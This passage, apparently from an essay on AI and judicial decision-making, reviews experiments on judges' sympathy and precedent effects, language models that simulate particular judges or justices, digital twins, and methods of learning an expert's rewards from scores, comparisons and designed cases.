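The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the materials. Some judges received a precedent that rejected the requirement, which favoured affirming the conviction. The others received one that stated the requirement, which favoured reversing it. Both precedents were weak, the first because its defendant belonged to the same army as the perpetrators, and the second because it mentioned the requirement only in passing while defining a different form of liability.

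The general's identity also varied. In one version he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who led a political party and had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's attitude after the war affects whether he aided the crimes.

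The judges affirmed 7 of 17 convictions of Horvat (41%) and 13 of 15 convictions of Vuković (87%). The precedent made almost no difference. The judges affirmed 61% of convictions when it favoured affirming and 64% when it favoured reversing. Law professors surveyed by the researchers had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

The judges' written reasons were almost entirely about law. By the appendix's count, 20 of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and only 10 of those followed it. Of the nine who discussed the precedent favouring reversal, seven declined to follow it, several because the remark was dicta, a comment that the earlier court did not need for its decision. Three judges declined to follow the opposite precedent, all in Horvat's favour, and one of them said the legal question was still open. These respectable legal arguments could have supported either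 verdict. No judge gave sympathy as a reason, and the one who mentioned Horvat's remorse dismissed it because it came after the war.

### How strong the evidence is

The sample was small, and some of the votes are doubtful because three judges entered a reversal although their reasons supported affirming. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) revisits the experiment with 31 judges and with the votes corrected. In that data, the judges affirmed 50% of Horvat's convictions and 93% of Vuković's.

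Two of the remaining reversals for Horvat came from judges who gave no legal reasons. One left the space blank and the other wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. One judge who affirmed Vuković's conviction also gave no reasons. Without these three judges, the gap falls from 43 points to 36. If the defendant made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

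One of the four groups also behaved oddly. The judges affirmed Horvat's conviction in four of six cases when the precedent favoured him, but in only four of ten when it was against him. Neither precedent nor sympathy would produce this pattern, but chance easily could in groups this small.

The time limit may have mattered too. One judge who affirmed wrote that the outcome could have been completely different with the usual time for review. Hurried judges might rely more on their feelings or on the trial court.

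The experiment also can't show which difference between the defendants moved the judges, because the two men differed in nationality, politics and remorse all at once. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) add that remorse may be legally relevant. A judge could arguably treat it as a sign that the general had lacked a guilty state of mind during the war, though none of the judges wrote this.

Larger studies found much smaller effects. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave versions of the same case to 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. Judges upheld Vuković's conviction nine percentage points more often than Horvat's, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Since the American gap was around 40 points, the gap among the other judges must have averaged roughly six.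 The precedents made a difference of five or six points, which chance could explain more easily. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was about twice as large but still uncertain, so citing a precedent is weak evidence that it influenced the judge's decision.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, then tested 61 federal judges on a car accident case, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

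So it would be rash to conclude that sympathy secretly decides most cases. The more consistent finding is that judges' verdicts depend less on the law they cite than their written opinions suggest. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed the few direct experiments and called the effect of law "puzzlingly weak". They also warn against attributing the unexplained differences between judges to bias, since these could just as well come from the law.

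A Chinese version of the experiment shows that judges may also leave out a good legal reason. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as a basis for a ruling, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases". In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 Chinese judges the war crimes appeal with one of three precedents. The strongest was a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision to acquit the general on the same facts. Judges who received it reversed the conviction 60% of the time, compared with 14% and 18% for the other two. They also spent about three times as long reading the precedents as reading statutes. Yet only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. A system trained on such opinions would greatly underestimate how much precedent influences Chinese judges.

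### Law students and language models

Spamann and Klöhn also gave the American version of the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. The students' verdicts depended strongly on the precedent and not detectably on the defendant, the opposite of the result for the judges. Posner and Saran then ran the case 100 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times for each version. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, using the corrected votes for the judges.

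| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | reversing | 67% | 44% | 64% |
| Unsympathetic | affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character. However, its 100 verdicts came from one model and vary only at random, whereas the 31 judges are different people with different views.

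The model's explanations were more legalistic than those of the judges or the students. It mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never discussed how the ruling might affect future behaviour, which 16% of the judges and 63% of the students did.

Posner and Saran next tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and instructing it to do the same. In its explanations, GPT-4o now wrote that Horvat's work for reconciliation did not excuse his conduct in the war. It still treated the two defendants alike, and it stopped responding to the precedent. This brought its overall rate of affirming closer to the judges', but its decisions still didn't depend on what had influenced theirs.

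Posner and Saran also asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges respond to morality and policy as well as rules. In the version with Horvat and a precedent against him, it affirmed every time, as before, and used policy arguments to defend the rule. The defendant's character made a difference only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. As they report the result, it then agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic man, the reverse of the judges' tendency.

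GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is now old. Posner and Saran repeated the original test with six other models, running each at two randomness settings. In ten of the twelve runs, all except the two with GPT-4.1, the model's verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Three runs, two with Llama 4 Scout and one with GPT-4.1, showed a sympathy effect in the same direction as the judges'. One run with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite effect. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect.

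All the models that responded to the defendant had read the whole file, while GPT-4o and two others had received summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have left out the subtle details that create sympathy. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of the materials, because those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

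Posner and Saran decided not to train GPT-4o further on published opinions. They argue that opinions leave out sympathy, ideology and similar influences, so a model trained on them would learn the official account of judging and would be unlikely to learn to consider those influences.

The argument applies best to a model that learns from judges' stated reasoning. If the opinions also describe the defendants, a model could learn to associate remorse with acquittal even if no judge mentions the connection. Posner and Saran concede that training might produce such statistical associations, but they do not count this as learning to consider sympathy. The model can also learn the association only if judges mention defendants' remorse, either in their reasoning or in their account of the facts.

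A model that copied the judges completely would let sympathy affect its verdicts and then justify them with precedent. Posner and Saran doubt that any democracy would accept an AI judge that concealed how it decided.

### What people know about their own reasons

The judges may have known that the defendant influenced their decisions and not said so, or they may have been unaware of it. They had little to gain from hiding it, since the experiment was anonymous and nobody's freedom depended on their decisions. If they were unaware, asking them to be more candid would not help.

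Psychologists have long suspected that people often don't know the real reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

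Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would. In another of their examples, participants read a job applicant's file and rated her on several qualities. The researchers had varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants were mostly wrong about how much each detail had influenced their ratings, and their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen a file. Their reports were accurate only for the ratings of intelligence, probably because everyone knows which details are relevant to it.

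In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that such experiments were an unfair test. The researchers can see an effect because they compare groups, while each participant sees only one version. Similarly, in the war crimes appeal, a judge who read only about Horvat could not observe what she would have done with Vuković.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. In that case they chose by comparing quality, as they reported, and position mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Similarly, a judge who finds a defendant hateful might read the evidence less charitably. If she then writes that the evidence persuaded her, she is accurately reporting the last step in a process that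 her dislike had already influenced.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations without comparing groups. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

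Hall, Johansson and Strandberg found in 2012 that choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, extends to moral opinions. They secretly reversed two of each person's answers in a survey, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of their original answer.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, but not that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false. Whether people notice a swap also depends on how they examine their choices. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

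Practice also makes parts of a skill automatic, which makes them harder for experts to describe. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway and compared the lessons with a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the three left out 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In separate interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with systematic questioning.

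The study is small, and its list may overstate the omissions, because a surgeon who doesn't use one of the listed steps would seem to have forgotten it. But even an honest and accurate explanation can leave out much of what a learner needs. A judge who explains why she admitted a document may not think to mention the ten things she checked first.

### In defence of written reasons

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while doing a task. Reports are less reliable when people explain afterwards why they did something, as judges do in published opinions. A recording of a judge thinking aloud as she read the file would be better evidence, but courts do not make such recordings.

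People can also report fairly accurately what influenced their choices if they have made many similar ones and know which features varied. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose repeatedly between options with several features, then to report how much each feature had mattered. The reports agreed quite closely with the weights the researchers calculated from the choices. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars may therefore know how much she weighs previous convictions, even if she could not say what influenced her in a single unusual case.

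A reason that an expert invents after reaching a verdict can still be a cause of later verdicts. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. A judge who reverses a conviction "because the defendant was under 21" commits herself to treating the next young defendant in the same way, or to explaining the difference. Such commitments may partly explain why profiles drawn from earlier opinions helped language models predict some Supreme Court votes.

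An opinion can also bind other judges. Spamann and colleagues point out that every US court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the constitution protects same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously decided otherwise. Lower courts have a further reason to follow precedent, because a higher court would overturn a contrary ruling. The researchers think precedent has little effect mainly when no earlier case directly answers the question, as in most of their experiment. A system that learns from opinions should therefore predict judges better where the law is settled than where it is open.

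Whether a system should learn the causes of a judge's verdicts or her justifications for them depends on its purpose. A lawyer who wants to predict a judge's ruling needs the causes, including any the judge would be embarrassed to admit. A court that wants help deciding appeals would not want a system to treat Horvat better than Vuković for the same acts, so GPT-4o's failure to acquire the judges' sympathy effect may be an advantage there. The reasons a judge is willing to defend in public are also evidence of which influences she considers legitimate, and verdicts alone do not provide that evidence.

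But judges may also leave out considerations that they would defend if they could. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' readiness to depart from rules may be a strength, because rules sometimes lead to bad results. If the law gives no weight to a defendant's youth, a judge who believes in mercy for the young has to justify leniency on some other ground. Her opinions will omit age whether she is lenient on principle or in a lapse she would regret. The Chinese judges left out precedent because of a rule about what they could cite, so a factor's absence from an opinion is poor evidence that the judge would disown it.

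## Language models built to decide like a particular judge

A judge's opinions only partly explain her decisions, but for most judges they are the longest record of reasoning anyone will ever have. A language model that learns from them can produce both a verdict and an argument for it. Researchers have mostly scored such models on their verdicts or style, and a model can do well on both without reasoning like the judge.

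In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) simulated the US Supreme Court of 2010 to 2016 with nine versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Hamilton first trained one model on opinions from the Court's unanimous cases, then made nine copies and trained each further on one justice's opinions. Given the topic of a new case, each copy wrote an opinion followed by a vote, and the majority decided the case.

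The simulated Court got 60% of 96 test cases right, compared with about 70% for the statistical predictors of the time. Accuracy for individual justices ranged from 65% for Samuel Alito to 50% for Antonin Scalia. The models cited precedents that don't exist. Hamilton took their better-than-chance votes as a sign that the Court's decisions may not always rest on coherent legal arguments. But the arguments a model invents aren't evidence of how the justices reasoned, since GPT-2 may have learned which side each justice usually favours on a topic and filled the opinion with legal-sounding text.

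Language models have improved greatly since then. Josh Blackman, who helped build one of the statistical predictors that outscored Hamilton's models, wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that AI had "completely obliterated all of our work". He argued that anyone can now get a far more accurate forecast by asking an AI agent.

### Turning opinions into a profile

Hamilton's models learned a justice's approach and applied it in a single process. LePhilBench, the benchmark Zheng and colleagues built to study legal philosophy and Supreme Court votes, tests compiling a justice's profile and predicting answers from it as separate steps.

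The researchers collected 489 Supreme Court cases decided between December 2005 and June 2025, each with exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent. For the test, they chose eleven justices and took the five most recent cases in which each justice wrote for the Court and the five most recent in which each wrote the dissent, 110 cases in all.

A model builds a justice's profile as follows:

1. Read each earlier opinion by the justice and answer fourteen questions about it. One asks whether judges should apply rules strictly or consider practical consequences, and another whether the constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves. The possible answers are A, B and "hard to say".
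2. Score A as −1, B as +1 and "hard to say" as 0.
3. For each question, average the scores that are not 0.

If 12 of a justice's opinions favour strict rules, 4 favour considering consequences and 10 give no indication, the score for that question is (−12 + 4) / 16 = −0.5. The profile consists of fourteen such scores.

To check the first step, three annotators with legal training answered the same questions about all 220 test opinions, which took each of them more than an hour per case. On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, compared with about 41% expected by chance. They agreed most, 76 to 81% of the time, on five questions, including whether an opinion favoured rules or consequences and whether it favoured the text of a law or its purpose. They agreed only about half the time on whether an opinion was politically conservative or liberal, and on whether it favoured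 treating everyone identically or correcting for disadvantage.

The models agreed with the annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. They also had trouble with the same questions, and answered "hard to say" more often where the annotators were divided. So current models can identify the philosophy in an opinion about as well as trained people. But if trained readers disagree about three labels in ten, a profile can only be a rough description. The labels also describe the reasoning an opinion expresses, which may not have caused the vote.

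### Predicting answers from the profile

In the second step, the model receives the facts of a new case, its central question in yes-or-no form, and the profile, but not the justice's name or side. Each case counts once for the author of the Court's opinion and once for the dissenter, so accuracy without a profile is necessarily 50%.

The table shows six of the ten models and the average of all ten.

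| Model | Gave the Court's answer without a profile | Correct with a profile, Court's opinions | Correct with a profile, dissents | Correct with a profile, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95% | 89% | 53% | 71% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 93% | 80% | 57% | 68% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 92% | 85% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 82% | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95% | 88% | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 92% | 83% | 20% | 52% |
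| Average of all ten | 91% | 83% | 41% | 62% |

The profiles contain useful information. With them, the models lost 8 points of accuracy on the Court's opinions and gained 31 on dissents. A meaningless profile might also change some of a model's answers, but the model would then lose as much accuracy on the Court's opinions as it gained on dissents. Even so, only two of the ten models predicted more than half of the dissents correctly.

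How a model combined the opinions mattered less. Halving an opinion's weight for every five years of its age raised the average gain in overall accuracy only from 11.7 to 11.9 points. Using only the latest opinion that gave a clear answer to each question reduced the gain to 8.8 points, so a justice's older opinions help.

### Remembered cases

Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time. Always choosing the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court in 57% of cases. Even the crowd forecasts that Zambrano lists, made before the decisions, were right about 81% of the time.

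The most likely explanation is that the models had learned the results in training, and Zheng and colleagues describe the answers as recall. The Court had decided every case by June 2025, and the companies released the models in 2026, after the opinions and plenty of commentary on them had appeared online. The prompt included an instruction not to use the actual outcome, but that doesn't remove what a model has learned.

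Memory may also have contributed to another result. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The models' estimated political positions were closer together than the justices', and most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by each party. The researchers attribute this to the many unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. Models that remembered the results would produce much the same pattern, because they would follow the Court's decisions rather than any one justice's votes.

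A model can also combine what it remembers of a case with a justice's profile. Suppose it has learned that a case divided the justices along party lines and that the state won. If the profile looks like a liberal's, the model can answer that the state should have lost, without applying any legal philosophy to the facts. Zheng and colleagues concede that the models may have learned both the decisions and the justices' habits in training. They add that a model can both memorise cases and learn general patterns of reasoning, and that it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

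When the researchers removed the question about conservatism and liberalism from the profile, the gain in accuracy fell only from 11.9 to 10.1 points. But the remaining questions cover originalism, deference to government and the protection of minorities, on which American conservatives and liberals tend to differ. The researchers say that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate cleanly.

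They also gave the models each of the fourteen numbers on its own, and thirteen improved the predictions. The exception was the number for whether a justice follows precedent or lets doctrine change. This fits Spaeth and Segal's finding that justices rarely follow precedents they dissented from. A justice's general attitude to precedent may be a poor guide because whether they follow a precedent depends so much on which one it is.

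### Writing like one judge

In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) tried to reproduce judges' written reasoning instead of their votes. They adapted a language model to individual Israeli judges, who write in Hebrew, a language with much less training text than English. Judgments are awkward training material because they mix reasoning with facts and procedure. They also contain answers but not the questions that people usually ask a language model to get them.

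Papernotes' *JudgeMeNot*, an online summary of the paper, describes how the researchers dealt with this:

1. One language model extracts the statements in which a judge reasons, and another checks them.
2. The models write a question that each statement would answer, and check that the two match.
3. A small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learns to predict the next word in the judge's full judgments.
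4. The same model then trains on the questions and statements.

The first two steps produced 62,051 reasoning sentences with matching questions. The third step is meant to teach the model the judge's vocabulary and style, and the fourth is meant to teach it her reasoning. Each judge has a separate set of added weights, which takes much less compute to train than a whole model. Doubling the data improved the results more than doubling the number of added weights.

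Razumenko and colleagues found that this two-stage training produced text closer to the judges' own than any alternative did, in wording, style and meaning. They also trained a classifier to tell real judicial text from generated text. According to Papernotes, its accuracy was as follows:

| Text the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two human judges | 84.3% |
| A judge and the unadapted model | 70.3% |
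| A judge and a model trained only on full judgments | 56.2% |
| A judge and a model trained only on questions and statements | 49.6% |
| A judge and the model with both stages of training | 49.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier could not distinguish the judges from the model with both stages of training, which is impressive for such a small model. The model trained only on questions and statements passed the test equally well, even though its text was less like the judges' by the other measures. A model can therefore pass without being the closest available copy of the judge.

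Similarity measures can also miss a reversal of the reasoning. If a judge wrote "the court finds that the delay in filing was excusable" and the model wrote "the court finds that the delay in filing was not excusable", ten of the model's eleven words would match hers, but the conclusion would be the opposite. And because the method works with separate statements, it does not model how a judge gets from one to the next over a whole case. Two judges might make the same points in a different order, and one might treat as decisive a point that the other mentions in passing.

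*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between sounding like a judge and responding like one. In the study, language models simulated questioning by named Supreme Court justices so that lawyers could practise for oral argument. People compared pairs of remarks and chose the more realistic one. With ties counted as half a win, the justices' real remarks won 41% of their comparisons, while the best simulator's remarks won 56%. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperform justices. Real justices also make routine remarks about procedure, which can seem less interesting than a pointed legal question.

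The researchers then changed the lawyer's last answer to one that conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. A real justice would presumably object, but the simulators did so less than 10% of the time. Adding a description of the justice's philosophy and politics to the prompt did not noticeably change how combative the questions were. Some simulators did capture differences in manner between justices. GPT-4o, for example, asked more neutral questions as Chief Justice John Roberts than as Justice Alito, which matches earlier research on the two men.

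### Digital twins outside the law

Researchers outside law have built "digital twins", models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. They can ask the person the same questions twice to measure how consistent her answers are. A Supreme Court justice normally decides a case only once, so nobody knows how often she would decide it the same way again. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how far a score of 71% is from the best possible score.

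*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used interviews with about 1,000 Americans. Participants also completed a personality questionnaire and answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, then repeated both about two weeks later. The researchers checked for survey questions that overlapped with the interview, since a model could answer those by copying from it.

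*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that twins based on the two-hour interviews scored 85% on the social survey. The score is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, not the share of answers the twin got right. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and her twin correctly predicts 68% of her answers, the twin scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%.

Twins that had only demographic information about the person scored about 70%, so the interview added about 15 points. *Identity from the Outside* calls this the strongest evidence available that a model can match a particular person, but says the test is deliberately narrow. It compares recorded answers and doesn't involve long conversations, changes over time or the opinions of people who know the person well.

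A twin may also score well without capturing much about the individual. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes will be right 90% of the time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore uses two correlations as well as accuracy. One measures whether the twins differ from each other on a task as the people do. The other measures whether a twin's pattern of answers across many questions matches that of the person it models. The tasks include 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment, so a good twin has to reproduce a person's mistakes as well as their opinions.

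The same measures would be useful for simulated judges. A model of nine justices could predict most votes correctly just by predicting that every decision will be unanimous, and the first correlation would reveal this. Researchers could estimate a judge's consistency by giving her disguised versions of cases she decided long ago.

### Separating reasoning from style and verdict

A model that reasons like a judge should agree with her even where it can't rely on her style, her politics or a memory of the result. Testing it on cases decided after its training rules out memory. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments from about fifteen years of Supreme Court cases. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024, which he had kept out of the training data. The model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case results,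 compared with 80% of votes and 76% of results for a crowd of human forecasters in the same term.

Some of this accuracy came from the justices' own remarks. Leaving out the oral arguments made the model much worse at predicting Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, but hardly affected its predictions for Justices Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. Like Dickinson's models, this one may detect a justice's doubts without showing the reasons for them.

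Models can also use politics as a shortcut when predicting new cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the following term. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

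In Stiglitz's test term, by contrast, June decisions were the easiest to predict, at 90% accuracy, although the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings that month. He thinks this is partly because those decisions followed ideological lines. Politics can therefore help predict the major cases in one term but lead to wrong predictions in the next.

To rule out that a model is relying on a justice's politics, researchers need cases in which the justice's politics and legal philosophy favour different answers. One example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Court held that a ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative who gives great weight to the text of a law, wrote the Court's opinion. A model that relied on his politics would probably have predicted the opposite vote.

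But Justices Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, also argued from the text. A profile that recorded all three men as textualists could not explain why they disagreed. To predict all three votes for the right reasons, a model would need a description of how each of them reads a statute, and a number between −1 and 1 holds far too little information for that.

Such cases are also scarce. The Court hears only 50 to 60 cases a term. If a tenth of them were conflict cases for a particular justice, there would be five or six a term to test a model on. A model that guessed would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five right. Testing a model of one justice this way could take several terms.

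Researchers can create more conflict cases by altering facts. If a model is built to decide like the appeals judge who makes exceptions for defendants under 21, changing a defendant's age from 20 to 22 should change its verdict where hers would change, but changing the name of his town should not. Posner and Saran ran this kind of test by swapping the two defendants in the war crimes appeal, and GPT-4o did not respond as the judges had.

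Zheng and colleagues suggest altering the profile too. If a model applies a justice's philosophy, reversing the profile's text-versus-purpose score should change its answers in cases about the meaning of a statute and have little effect in other cases. If the model has merely recognised the justice, its answers may hardly change. A similar test could show whether a model's written argument affects its verdict. Hamilton's models wrote the opinion before the vote, so one could replace that opinion with one for the other side and see whether the vote changes.

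These alterations show what a model responds to, but checking whether the judge responds to the same things requires knowing how she would decide the altered case, and court records contain only her decision in the original. Sójka and colleagues faced this problem when they substituted other judges in their tribunal cases.

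## What questions, scores and designed cases add

Court records show how a judge decided the cases that came before her. By questioning her, someone can also find out how she would decide other cases, or what she thinks of hearings that other people ran. Her answers can remove some of the ambiguity in her record, but each way of asking depends on an assumption about how she answers.

### Grading other people's attempts

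Many people can judge a performance they could not give themselves. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) studies a method that relies on this. The expert watches an attempt at a task and gives it one score at the end. The attempt can be bad, and it can come from a novice or from the learning system.

The learner assumes that each score equals the total reward the expert sees in the attempt, w · ψ. The vector ψ lists the attempt's discounted feature totals, which the learner can observe, and w holds the unknown weights. Each score gives one linear equation in those weights. With k features, k sufficiently different attempts determine the weights. With more attempts, the learner uses linear regression to find the weights that fit best.

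Scores can resolve an ambiguity that choices in a single court leave open. In the earlier example of the judge who can order a medical report before deciding, two sets of rewards fitted her choices equally well. One gave −0.3 for ordering the report and 1 for deciding with a useful report, and the other gave 0.5 for ordering and 0 for deciding. Watching her in a second court would distinguish the two, and so would her scores for three hearings in the first.

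| Hearing | Score if she values informed decisions | Score if she likes ordering reports |
|---|---|---|
| She decides at once | 0 | 0 |
| She orders a report, and a useful one arrives | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| She orders a report, and no useful one arrives | −0.3 | 0.5 |

This works only if she scores what happened. Suppose she values informed decisions but thinks it unfair to blame anyone for bad luck, so she gives both hearings with a report 0.5, the expected value of ordering one. The regression will then assign the value to ordering reports instead of to informed decisions. Burchfiel and colleagues explicitly assume that the score approximates the sum of the expert's rewards.

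The attempts also have to include rulings that follow one consideration against the other. Scores for verdicts in the 100 appeals where precedent and sympathy agreed would show only the sum of the two weights. A score for one ruling that follows precedent against sympathy would show the weight on precedent. It would also distinguish a judge with weights of 1 and 0 from one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, even though the two decide all four kinds of case identically.

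Inaccurate scores do limited damage. If no score is off by more than δ, and the fitted weights reproduce every given score to within ε, the learner's policy is at most 2(δ + ε) worse than the best one. If δ is 3 points and ε is 2, the gap is at most 10 points. The guarantee requires the feature totals of both policies to be averages of those in the scored attempts, so it may not hold if the best policy is unlike anything the expert graded.

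Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite photograph divided into 1,350 squares, with rewards ranging from 10 for road to −10 for trees. A program acted as the expert, scoring random walks by adding up their rewards and distorting the totals. With errors of up to 100% in each score, nine walks were enough to learn a policy worth almost 80% of the best one. With 30 walks and scores rounded to five levels, the learned policy was worth over 80% of the best. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers counted the worst terrain as zero, so even aimless wandering scores above zero.

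The learned rewards also worked well on another part of the photograph, although the walkers there had moved differently from the learner and had often taken wrong turns. But the simulated expert's errors were random, whereas a human judge might consistently mark down nervous lawyers. The regression would then count calmness as something she values in a lawyer.

### Choosing the better of two

Scoring requires the expert to keep to one scale. A judge who marks more harshly in the afternoon will distort her scores, but she may still be able to say which of two draft rulings is better. The usual model of such a comparison is the noisy choice rule with two options:

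P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B))).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two drafts, and β is her consistency. Only the difference in reward matters, so a comparison cannot show whether either draft is good or how she values the features they share. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of two paths to the same goal, one of which crosses a rug. A person's choice between them is evidence of how they feel about crossing the rug, but not of how much they value reaching the goal.

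Each comparison also provides little information. If the expert is perfectly consistent and her reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer rules out one of two regions of possible weights. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. If her answers are noisy, repeated comparisons also show how strong her preference is, but only relative to how consistent she is, as with her verdicts.

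### Putting conflict cases to the judge

The choice of question often matters more than the form of the answer. The judge's 100 appeals came from two of the four possible combinations of precedent and sympathy. They leave four rules that she might be following:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Follows precedent | Follows sympathy | Reverses only if both favour it | Affirms only if both favour it |
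|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| affirming | unsympathetic | affirm | affirm | affirm | affirm |
| reversing | sympathetic | reverse | reverse | reverse | reverse |
| affirming | sympathetic | affirm | reverse | affirm | reverse |
| reversing | unsympathetic | reverse | affirm | affirm | reverse |

A researcher can write one appeal for each row. This is a factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors under study. If the judge makes no mistakes, her verdicts in the bottom two rows identify the rule. The researcher can use the top two rows to check the test itself, because if the judge decides those cases differently than she always has in court, she may not be treating the test cases as real.

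If she departs from her rule at random in 10% of cases, the researcher can write five versions of each appeal, with different names and details, and take the majority verdict in each row. The majority will be wrong in any one row less than 1% of the time, so 20 decisions are enough to identify her rule with about 98% probability, which no number of ordinary appeals could do.

Active learning automates the choice of question. The program calculates which question should reduce its uncertainty most, on average, and asks it. If the four rules are equally likely and she slips 10% of the time, a conflict case provides about 0.53 bits of information and an ordinary case none. DAgger also asks the expert about selected situations, but they come from the learner's own attempts.

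Jeon and colleagues used a similar calculation to choose between kinds of question. In simulated navigation tasks, their program could ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were best at first because each one ruled out many rewards at once, but they soon stopped adding much. Comparisons were then better for fine adjustments. The simulated person made no mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well this order works with real people.

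Designed cases have limits too. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a judge. Statisticians can estimate the separate effects of up to 11 factors from 12 cases, using a design that Plackett and Burman published in 1946, but only if the factors don't change each other's effects. A judge who weighs education differently in fraud and drug cases would break that assumption. And no design will reveal that she is lenient to defendants under 21 unless somebody thinks to vary their age.

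Longer tasks are harder to design. A researcher can write an appeal with any combination of facts, but a whole hearing has many connected steps. Burchfiel and colleagues proved that finding a policy with a given set of expected feature totals is strongly NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method that works in every case.

### Grading each step

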